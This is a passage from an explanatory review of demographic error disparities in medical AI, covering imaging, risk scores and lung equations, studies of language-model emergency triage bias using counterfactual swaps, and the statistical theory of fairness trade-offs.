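Results by race vary from product to product. Lunit's software missed more cancers in Black women than in white women (29% against 23%), with no lower false positive rate to offset this (7% in both groups). In a test on 7,519 exams, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Hologic promotes research on AI breast cancer detection*, Hologic's software had lower sensitivity for Black women than for Hispanic women (88.6% against 91.5%) but higher specificity (61.2% against 57.6%). This fits the opposite-error pattern, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance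 gaps* found that, for another model, neither race nor age predicted false positives after adjusting for other factors, but dense breast tissue did. So iCAD's higher false alarm rate for Black women doesn't seem to be a general feature of mammography software.

The largest recent studies come from Britain. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on 115,973 women, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The software detected 54% of these cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The study found no systematic disparities between demographic groups, but its calibration check suggested that the software somewhat overcalled cancer in Asian women and women in their fifties, mostly at thresholds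 outside the range in use.

The imaging machine made a bigger difference. Google's software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. So patient groups screened at different sites could have different error rates because of the equipment.

Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, simulated the use of AI as a second reader on 306,839 British exams. Gaps between groups stayed almost the same as with two human readers. This result is reassuring about the workflow but gives little information about the software's own errors, because the software replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first, and any disagreement went to another human.

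Oberije and colleagues report cancers detected per 1,000 women and positive predictive values for each group, neither of which is an error rate. With two human readers, the figures work out to about 42 false alarms per 1,000 women under 60 and 29 per 1,000 older women, a difference in the same direction as among the Emory radiologists. The share of cancers missed in each group can't be calculated from these figures.

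### Liver and heart disease

In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) rebuilt four types of published model that detect liver disease from blood tests. The data covered 583 patients in India, of whom 416 had liver disease and only 142 were women. Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 79%.

| Model | Accuracy, men minus women (points) | Extra misses in women (points) | Extra false alarms in men (points) |
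|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | +3.0 | 21.0 | 7.4 |
| Logistic regression | −2.9 | 24.1 | 18.2 |
| Support vector machine | −3.0 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Naive Bayes | −2.7 | 19.3 | 8.2 |

Three of the four models were slightly more accurate for women, but all four missed more disease in women and raised more false alarms in men.

Straw and Wu also report AUCs that favour men in three of the models, but they seem to have calculated these from the models' yes-or-no answers instead of their scores. The study therefore doesn't show how well the models ranked patients of either sex. Each AUC gap equals half the difference between the last two columns, which is the formula for a gap in balanced accuracy. For the random forest, (21.0 − 7.4) / 2 = 6.8, which matches the reported gap.

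The main tables give gaps instead of rates, but for logistic regression the accuracies for each sex allow an estimate. The model missed roughly 57% of sick women and 33% of sick men, and it flagged about 8% of healthy women and 26% of healthy men. On normal curves, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.81 for women and 0.78 for men, so a score shift alone could explain the result. (The estimate assumes that the test data included artificial healthy patients, which Straw and Wu had generated to balance the sample. The original mix of patients can't produce the published figures.)

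These findings come from very few women, only 50 of whom were healthy. The very small p values come from 100 repeats on the same patients, so they are weak evidence that the results would hold for other patients.

Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, found errors in the same directions in models that predict death among 299 patients with heart failure. Average accuracy was 84%. In 13 of 16 experiments, the models missed a significantly larger share of deaths among women than among men, by 3 to 18 percentage points. The gap in false alarms was smaller, at up to 10 points, and men usually had more of them. Unlike in the glaucoma data, prevalence can't explain this, since 32% of each sex died. The dataset is again small, with only 34 deaths among women.

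Straw and colleagues reviewed 60 earlier papers on heart failure models, and only three drew attention to sex differences in performance.

### Skin lesions

Skin lesion models show different patterns for age and skin tone. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested the model that won a 2020 melanoma detection contest on 603 lesions from a New York cancer centre, 95 of them melanomas. They set the threshold to give a sensitivity of about 95%.

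| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 32 | 63 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Missed | 6% | 3% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 76% |

The model raised far more false alarms in older patients, although its AUC was about the same in both groups. It missed two melanomas in each group, too few to show whether it under-diagnoses younger patients. When the target sensitivity is this high, a shift in scores appears mostly as false alarms.

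The size of the age gap depends on the patients. On the contest's own 10,982 images, the model's false positive rate was about 30% for both patients under 50 and older patients. But when Dominique and colleagues searched for groups with inaccurate risk estimates, age mattered more than any other patient characteristic in both datasets.

Lotfinia and colleagues had enough cancers in their data to measure both missed cancers and false positives. Sensitivity and false positive rate differed significantly by age in all eight of their skin models, and the median gap was 32 false positives per 100 benign images. Sensitivity differed significantly by sex in seven models, and the false positive rate did in five. None of the differences in AUC was significant.

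For skin tone, the evidence points more towards poorer ranking on darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* combined six studies that reported results by Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs in six steps from very light to very dark. The AUC was 0.89 for the three lighter types and 0.82 for the three darker ones, a gap that changing the threshold alone can't close.

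Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type on any measure. The two results are compatible because their test would typically have missed an AUC gap smaller than 0.074.

*Predictive Representativity* (2025) reports that, on darker skin, positive predictive value fell much more than sensitivity or specificity did. This drop is weak evidence that the model performs worse on darker skin, because positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is in each group.

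A study of the chatbot ChatGPT-4o, summarised in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, found lower sensitivity and specificity on darker skin. For melanoma, sensitivity was 100% on the two lightest skin types and 43% on the two darkest. But judging by the width of the confidence intervals, each group had only five to seven melanomas, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

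In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, four apps named the correct condition in 25% of images of the lightest skin and 18% of images of the darkest. Their sensitivity for cancer was poor across skin types, averaging 47% with no significant difference between them.

### Risk scores

Opposite errors in risk scores first appear as poor calibration, with predicted risks too high in one group and too low in another.

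The Framingham Offspring score for type 2 diabetes overestimated risk for white adults and underestimated it for Black adults in a 2023 study by Cronjé and colleagues, *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*. The study used survey data on 9,987 American adults without diagnosed diabetes and compared the average predicted risk in each group with national figures for new cases. Two other diabetes scores overestimated risk in both groups, but more so for white adults. The national figures came from surveillance, not from following the people whose risk the scores had predicted, which weakens the comparison.

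Once an insurer or a doctor applies a cut-off to a risk score, these errors become misses and false alarms. *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion* examines Pennsylvania's criteria for insuring extra breast imaging, which use a breast cancer risk score. Among women with a normal mammogram who were diagnosed with cancer within a year, the criteria covered 29% of white women and no Black women. Among those who stayed free of cancer, the criteria covered 7% of white women and 2% of Black women. Black women therefore had a higher rate of misses and a lower rate of false alarms than white women. There were few such cancers, so the true share covered among Black women with cancer could be as high as 20%.

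Opposite errors can also be hidden within one sex. FIB-4, which uses blood tests to estimate the risk of liver scarring, has the same cut-offs for men and women. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* notes that FIB-4 may overestimate risk in women before menopause and underestimate it afterwards. If so, the two errors could cancel out when all women are compared with men.

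### Lung function equations

The largest example is the lung function test, which doesn't involve AI. A patient blows into a device that measures the volume of air, and software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For years the standard equations also used race and gave lower expected volumes for Black people, so the same measurement could count as normal for a Black patient and impaired for a white one.

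Newer equations, published in 2022, leave race out. They raise the expected volume for Black patients and lower it for white patients, so the cut-off for a normal result rises for Black patients and falls for white patients. Suppose the lowest normal volume for a Black patient rises from 2.8 to 3.2 litres. A patient who blows 3.0 litres is then reclassified from normal to impaired without any change in the lungs.

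In 2024, Diao and colleagues estimated the consequences for the United States in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*. They projected that diagnoses of non-obstructive impairment, in which lung volumes are low but the airways are not narrowed, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. The breathing of about 12.5 million people would be classified differently. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

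The change would hardly have affected an overall performance score. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well, and their C statistics (a version of the AUC for outcomes over time) differed by no more than 0.011.

These projections count changed diagnoses, not errors. If the race-neutral equations are right, the old ones under-diagnosed Black patients and over-diagnosed white patients. If the old equations were right, the new ones make the reverse mistakes. Similar C statistics can't show which equations are right, and there is no independent test for impairment comparable to a biopsy for a tumour.

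## Language models that rank patients by urgency

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, a step called triage. The dominant scale in the United States, the Emergency Severity Index, runs from level 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, to level 5, for stable patients who probably need no tests or procedures. Language models can assign a level from a short written description of the patient. A model over-triages when it assigns a more urgent level than the patient's condition warrants, and under-triages when it assigns a less urgent one.

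These models have no visible cut-off, but if the word "Black" or "homeless" in a patient's description tends to raise the urgency they assign, the effect resembles a score shift. Patients in that group are over-triaged more often and under-triaged less often than they otherwise would be.

### Swapping the patient's description

Researchers usually test these models for bias by submitting the same case several times and changing only the demographic description. In one example from *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a 47-year-old man has a fever two days after a medical procedure. Two versions of the case are identical except that one calls him "White" and the other "Black". A team of five copies of one model assigned the White version to triage level 3 and the Black version to level 2.

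Comparisons of real patient groups mix the model's behaviour with differences in age, disease and hospital, which made the chest radiograph gaps hard to interpret. Changing only the patient's race in a case removes those differences. This test can show that the model treats the two versions differently even when nobody knows the correct triage level, but without that level it can't show which answer is wrong. The model may have under-triaged the White version of this man or over-triaged the Black one.

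A swap also changes only a word or two, whereas real patients differ in how they describe pain, what medicines they take and what earlier doctors wrote about them. A model could pass every swap test and still under-triage real Black patients. Comparing real groups would reveal that, but requires a reliable record of how urgent each case was. The record usually comes from a triage nurse, whose judgement may be biased.

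Some language models also give different answers when asked the same question again. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues ran ten models five times on the same 352 children's cases in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026). Seven models gave identical answers every time. One small medical model, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same urgency level in all five runs for only 4% of cases, and the researchers dropped it from the study.

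### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran the largest swap test of emergency cases. They gave nine language models 1,000 cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

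The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

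*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found that it did no better than GPT-4o, and apparently did worse on several measures. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these results may not hold for its current ones.

### Race swaps in 120 emergency cases

Wang and colleagues used 120 real cases from a Boston emergency department and five models that anyone can download. Each reading in the table is the median of the first answers that five copies of a model give before exchanging anything. Each model produced 1,440 pairs of readings, one for the Black version of a case and one for the White version.

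| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Pairs that differ | Average gap, in levels | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 25 | 7.3% | 0.038 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 127 | 26 | 10.6% | 0.056 | 1.04 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93 | 24 | 8.1% | 0.048 | 0.79 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 6.2% | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 11 | 7.6% | 0.053 | 1.01 |

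The average gap for Qwen3 is small because most pairs didn't differ and some of the differences cancel out. Of the 1,440 pairs, 93% received the same urgency level. The other 105 differed by one level, 80 in one direction and 25 in the other, so the net average is 0.038 of a level. Ignoring direction, the average would be 0.073, so cancellation roughly halves it.

Some of these changes would have happened without any swap, since Wang and colleagues ran the models at a setting that adds randomness. Random changes should go equally in both directions, so they could explain most of the 25 times the White version was rated more urgent, but not the excess of 55 in the other direction. The 1,440 pairs come from only 120 cases, which makes them weaker evidence than 1,440 independent pairs would be, but the difference runs in the same direction in all five models.

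The last column compares single answers with the level the hospital recorded, for the 60 cases used to check accuracy. The average error is 16 to 28 times the race gap, so for most patients the models' general inaccuracy matters far more than the race label. But the gap comes from a few patients who move a whole level because of the word that gives their race, while most patients are unaffected.

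### Teams of models

Hospitals may use several copies of a model as a team, in the hope that discussion corrects individual mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested five copies in four arrangements, in which each copy read the answers of all the others, of two neighbours, of only the copy before it in a chain, or of a central copy that read all the answers. A final step then combined the five answers into one decision.

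The models rated the Black version of a case as more urgent on average in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, by 0.019 to 0.069 of an urgency level. The gap was largest when every copy of Mistral read all the others' answers. Mistral then rated the Black version as more urgent in 35 of 360 pairs and the White version in 10. Discussion can't correct a tendency that all the copies share, though it does let them outvote an odd answer from one copy.

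Wang and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that every model has at least one arrangement that keeps or enlarges its original gap. The copies give their first answers before any discussion, so a model's starting gap should be the same in all four arrangements. Mistral's starting gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086, which must be chance, and the gaps after discussion varied no more than that.

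An accuracy check would hardly reveal the difference in urgency. Average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.044 of a level, and Wang and colleagues call the models equally accurate for both groups. However, 0.044 is about as large as the race gap in urgency, so equal accuracy and unequal urgency contrast less than they seem to. Average error also doesn't show whether a rating was too urgent or not urgent enough. The models mostly under-triaged, so when they rated the Black version as more urgent, that rating was often closer to the recorded level.

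Reading the models' explanations wouldn't help either. When the researchers asked two of the models to explain every answer, the team's decisions differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those 62 pairs mentioned race.

### Sex swaps and random changes

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the patient's sex and first name in 9,346 cases from the same Boston hospital. They also ran a version without the name, age and sex, which should make the two descriptions in each pair identical, so any remaining difference in their urgency ratings is random.

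| Model | Woman less urgent, per 100 pairs | Man less urgent, per 100 pairs | Pairs that differ | Pairs that differ without name, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 21.0 | 22.8 | 43.8% | 63.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.7 | 5.0 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 5.2 | 4.7 | 9.9% | 4.8% |

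Inconsistency, not a reaction to the patient's sex, probably explains most of what looks like extreme cancellation in Nemotron's results. The model changed its answer in 44% of pairs, yet the shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points. It changed its answer even more often when the two descriptions were the same. Young and Matthews treated anything above 5% as more than random variation, but they had repeated identical inputs only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 answers changed. The last column suggests that the 5% limit is far too low for three of the other models.

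Gemini's results are better evidence of opposite changes that cancel out. Almost none of its differences are random, and they run in both directions, leaving a net 1.7 per 100 pairs against women. Some of them may have nothing to do with sex, though. In a separate test, replacing a first name with another typical of the same sex and race changed 18.5% of Gemini's answers, although that test used a different online service.

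DeepSeek's total number of changed ratings is no higher than chance would produce, but random changes should lower the woman's urgency and the man's equally often. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times.

GPT-4.1-Nano treats the sexes about equally overall, but this average hides opposite tendencies in younger and older patients. Among patients under 45, it rated the woman as less urgent 0.8 times as often as it did the man. Among those 65 and over, it did so 1.68 times as often.

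### The same number of changes in opposite directions

Aljohani and colleagues used a slightly different method. They first asked for an urgency level without giving any social details, then added a single phrase about the patient's race, language, housing, insurance or some other circumstance and asked again.

With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the added phrases made 20.4% of answers more urgent and 20.3% less urgent. The average change was 0.009 of a level, while the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, was 0.68. This model had given identical answers in all repeat runs, so the phrases caused the changes. A few phrases, such as arrival by ambulance, may be medically relevant, but those about race, language, housing and income also changed many answers in both directions.

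Simply counting changes can hide a difference between groups too, as the results for Qwen2.5-7B show.

| Phrase added | Answers changed | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

When the phrase about stable housing changed the model's answer, the child nearly always moved down the queue, but when the phrase about homelessness changed it, the child usually moved up. The share of answers that changed hides this difference and makes the model seem equally sensitive to both descriptions.

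### Which fixes worked

Telling a model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. Aljohani and colleagues' instructions already told every model to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar details, but the changes still happened. In Young and Matthews' study, a fairness instruction reduced Gemini's ratio of changes against women to changes against men from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's only from 2.15 to 2.12. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports a better result from Omar's 2025 study, in which prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. Safety instructions had limited and inconsistent effects in a test of 16 models described in UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026).

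Wang and colleagues tried three such fixes on their teams.

- A fairness instruction at the final step changed the gap by about 0.02 of a level at most, sometimes in the wrong direction.
- Removing race from the case description at the final step did no better, because the copies' answers already reflected it.
- Warning every copy about stereotypes and asking it to set them aside made the gap larger in 17 of 20 combinations.

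Removing race from the case before any copy of the model sees it prevents the label from creating a gap, because the Black and White versions are then identical. This barely changed accuracy. Averaging the decisions for the different versions also prevents the gap by design.

Wang and colleagues prefer a more elaborate method in which each of the five copies gets a different version of the patient's case: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unlabelled. When every copy received all the others' answers, the gap between the answers for the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, the gap grew in three of the five models. The final step produces one decision for the patient whatever the label, so the method guarantees equal treatment, just as leaving the label out does. Wang and colleagues argue that it could be more useful when other details still reveal the patient's race,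 but these experiments didn't test that.

Contextual details are the main limit on what removing labels can achieve. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tests how positive and negative wordings of the same detail change the triage level a model assigns. Young and Matthews cite this work as evidence that bias can persist without any explicit label. They removed age along with sex, which also deprives the model of information it needs, since age matters medically.

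Extra training worked best in Aljohani and colleagues' study. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 case descriptions with the urgency levels nurses had assigned, plus 245 cases written in the style of the triage handbook. The share of answers that changed fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. The trained model still rated every case more urgent when the added phrase said the child was having a seizure, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore additions. But if the nurses' levels were biased, the model may have learned that bias through other details in the notes, and a swap test wouldn't detect it.

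### How often nurses and chatbots get it wrong

The largest study of human triage covered 5.3 million adult visits to 21 American emergency departments and compared the urgency levels nurses assigned with what each patient turned out to need. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) reports that nurses over-triaged 28.9% of the visits and under-triaged 3.3%. They under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients, and Black men 41% more often than white women.

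ChatGPT Health, the consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, often made both errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written for the study. Each case was submitted under 16 conditions, which varied race, sex, barriers to care and whether someone played down the symptoms. The error rates in the table below come from AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems, collecting 150 answers from each.

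| Who assigned the urgency | Compared with | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, 21 departments | What the patient needed | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' five models, race left out | Level the hospital recorded | 6% to 27% | 37% to 53% |
| ChatGPT Health | Three doctors' judgement | 65% of non-urgent cases | 52% of emergencies |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | Level set in advance | 5.3% | 4.7% |
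| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Level set in advance | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | Level set in advance | 7.3% | 13.3% |

These rates don't show whether nurses or models are better. The nurses' 3.3% is a share of all visits, most of which were not emergencies, whereas ChatGPT Health's 52% is a share of emergencies only. A closer comparison is the nurses' error rate among patients who needed a life-saving intervention, about a third of whom they did not place in the most urgent category. Wang and colleagues' study found much higher error rates for models than those reported for nurses, but it measured errors against the hospital's own triage levels. If that hospital over-triages as often as the 21 departments did, some of the models' under-triage was correct.

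ChatGPT Health also makes opposite errors at the two ends of the urgency scale, partly because it can only under-triage an emergency and only over-triage someone who can safely stay at home. A group that arrives sicker would therefore be under-triaged more often even if the chatbot treated every group alike. This is a good reason to supplement comparisons of real groups with tests that change only the patient's group in an otherwise identical case.

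There is little evidence on both errors for each patient group. The abstract of the ChatGPT Health study, quoted by MedicalBrief, reports no significant effect of race or gender but adds that the confidence intervals "did not exclude clinically meaningful differences". The study of breathing problems doesn't report results separately for each patient group.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses with two older models on 1,505 children. Nurses triaged 54% of girls and 53% of boys correctly, ChatGPT 4o 76% of both, and Grok 3 47% of both. For children up to age two, nurses' accuracy fell to 40%, while ChatGPT 4o's was 77%. Equal accuracy for girls and boys could still hide over-triage of one sex and under-triage of the other.

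### Whether the models' gap offsets human bias

Wang and colleagues reject the argument that if nurses under-triage Black patients, a model can help by rating those patients as more urgent. They object that the extra urgency depends on the patient's identity and not on medical need, and that over-triage takes staff and beds away from others.

The human gap and the models' shift also differ in size. The overall under-triage rate is 3.3%, so a 19% higher rate for Black patients means roughly 0.6 extra cases per 100 visits. The models' team decisions raised the urgency of cases labelled as Black patients by a net 2 to 7 levels per 100 cases. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures errors in real patients and the second measures the effect of a label, but the models could more than reverse the human gap.

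For women, at least some models would add to human bias instead. Young and Matthews cite a French study that used a language model to examine triage in more than 150,000 emergency admissions. Identical patients received a less urgent level about 2.1% more often when described as female. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes this kind of audit, in which researchers train a model to predict triage decisions, then swap the patient's sex and see whether the predicted level changes. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash also tend to assign less urgent levels to patients described as female.

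Even if the human and machine gaps were equal and opposite, they would probably affect different patients. A Black patient whom a nurse wrongly sends to the waiting room is not helped when a model moves another Black patient with a minor injury up the queue. The average urgency for the two groups would match, but some patients would still be under-triaged and others over-triaged.

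## Finding out why the groups differ

Researchers can measure how the word "Black" affects a language model's output by changing only that word in a case. They can't change the race of the patient in a radiograph, so for images and risk scores they have to infer the cause of a gap between groups from patterns in the data. If they get the cause wrong, the fix can leave patients worse off. This can happen when a hospital retrains its model but one group simply has more disease, or when it moves a threshold but the real problem is errors in its records.

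### When one group has more disease

Opposite errors can arise without any fault in the model. Suppose two more invented groups, E and F, each have 10,000 patients. In both, healthy patients' scores average 0 and sick patients' scores average 2, on the same bell-shaped curves as before and with no shift. The groups differ only in prevalence, which is 10% in E and 30% in F.

This time the model converts each score into a risk, and the risk is exactly right in each group. For these curves the conversion is

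odds of disease at score s = odds of disease in the group × e^(2s − 2)

Suppose the hospital flags everyone with a risk of 20% or more, which means odds of at least 1 to 4. Before the score is considered, the odds of having the disease are 1 to 9 in group E and 3 to 7 in group F. A patient in E reaches a 20% risk at a score of 1.41, and a patient in F reaches it at 0.73. The patient in E needs a higher score because the disease is rarer in that group.

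| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Sick patients missed | 276 of 1,000 | 306 of 3,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| False alarms | 720 of 9,000 | 1,628 of 7,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 62% |

By its error rates, the model under-diagnoses group E and over-diagnoses group F, even though every risk it reports is correct and the same 20% threshold applies to every patient. Something similar may explain the glaucoma results.

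Hiding the group from the model would make the error rates equal. A model trained on E and F together, given only the score, would use the combined prevalence of 20%, and its estimated risk would reach 20% at a score of 1.0 for every patient. Sensitivity would be 0.84 and the false positive rate 0.16 in both groups. But the actual risk at that score is 10% in E and 30% in F. The model would also miss 52 more cases and raise 191 more false alarms among the 20,000 patients. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this holds generally. When only prevalence differs, a model that cannot tell the groups apart has equal error rates but wrong risks. The best possible model that can tell them apart has correct risks and, in general, unequal error rates.

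### Why no model can satisfy every measure

Two proofs of this conflict came out of the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that any yes-or-no test must obey:

false positive rate = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value] × sensitivity

If a test had a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 50% in both E and F, its false positive rate would have to be 9% in E and 34% in F. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even a carefully built score with the same predictive value and sensitivity for both groups would therefore have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

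*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for predicted risks, before anyone applies a cut-off. It sets three conditions: the risks are calibrated in each group, sick patients have the same average predicted risk in both groups, and so do healthy patients. All three can hold only if the groups have equal prevalence or the model predicts perfectly.

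To see why, let x be the average predicted risk of the sick, y the average predicted risk of the healthy, and p the prevalence. In a calibrated group, the average predicted risk over everybody equals the prevalence, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p ÷ (1 − p). If two groups share x and y but have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction, but they don't recommend which condition to give up.

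*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that error rates are a poor guide to fairness whenever risk differs between groups, because they average over patients far from the cut-off. Any sensible rule would flag a patient with a 90% risk. Having more such patients raises a group's sensitivity, regardless of how the model treats borderline cases. The paper recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race if that helps, and applying one cut-off to everyone. In data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a score that ignored sex overstated the risk for women.

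Even so, a missed patient suffers the same harm whatever caused the miss. As Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note, a patient whom a model wrongly clears gets no treatment when it is needed most. A sick patient in E has a 28% chance of being missed, against 10% in F. Raising E's sensitivity to F's level would find 174 more cases but cause 1,373 more false alarms among E's other patients, about eight for each extra case. By choosing a 20% cut-off, the hospital had decided to accept at most four. Error rates therefore show who bears the harm, but they can't establish that the model is at fault.

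To check whether prevalence is the cause, an evaluator first compares it between the groups. Equal prevalence, as in the heart failure data, rules it out. If prevalence differs, the evaluator next checks what share of patients near the cut-off are sick. For E and F, that share is 20% in each group. For A and B, the groups with shifted scores, it is 3.9% and 23.2%, although the two pairs have similar error rates and AUCs.

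A model can pass this check and still be useless. One that gave everyone in E a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but would never flag anybody. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about banks that judge applicants only by their neighbourhood. The banks' risk estimates can be right on average even though they refuse loans to creditworthy people. The AUC would reveal the medical model's failure, because it would be 0.5 in E.

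### When the records are wrong

All of this assumes the records correctly show who is sick. Suppose a group of 10,000 patients has a true prevalence of 10%, but doctors have recorded 30% of the sick patients as healthy. The model flags every score of 1.0 or more, again without any shift. The effect on the measured error rates depends on which sick patients were recorded as healthy.

| | True state | 30% of cases unrecorded, at random | The 300 lowest-scoring cases unrecorded |
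|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted as sick | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| False alarms | 1,428 of 9,000 | 1,680 of 9,300 | 1,569 of 9,300 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 18% | 17% |

In the middle column, 252 correct detections are counted as false alarms, so the measured false-alarm rate is 18% when the true rate is 16%. In the last column, doctors missed the same faint cases as the model, so the model's sensitivity appears to be perfect.

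Training on such records does more damage. If group E's records omit 30% of cases at random, a model that can recognise the group will learn risks that are 30% too low. A patient then needs a true risk of about 29% to reach the 20% cut-off. True sensitivity in E falls from 72% to 64% and the false positive rate falls from 8% to 5%, so the model misses more cases and raises fewer false alarms, the usual pattern of opposite errors. But the predicted risks match the faulty records exactly, so checking calibration against those records can't detect the fault, although it can separate a difference in prevalence from a score shift.

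The check that works is to establish the true diagnosis for a sample of patients in another way, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a fresh reading by experts who know neither the patient's group nor the model's answer. The best place to start is with apparent false alarms, the patients whom the model flagged but who are recorded as healthy. In the middle column, 15% of them are real cases, so experts who re-read 200 would find about 30. Among the patients who are recorded as healthy and whom the model did not flag, fewer than 1% are sick. The experts still need to read some of these, because otherwise they will find only the errors in the records whose correction makes the model look better.

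### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Accurate records can also measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of its score and referred those from the 55th to the 96th to their doctors for a decision (Chicago Booth, *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*). The score predicted future health care costs, and did so equally well for Black and white patients.

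Cost is a poor measure of illness, however, when some patients get less care than others. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, the Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than the white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

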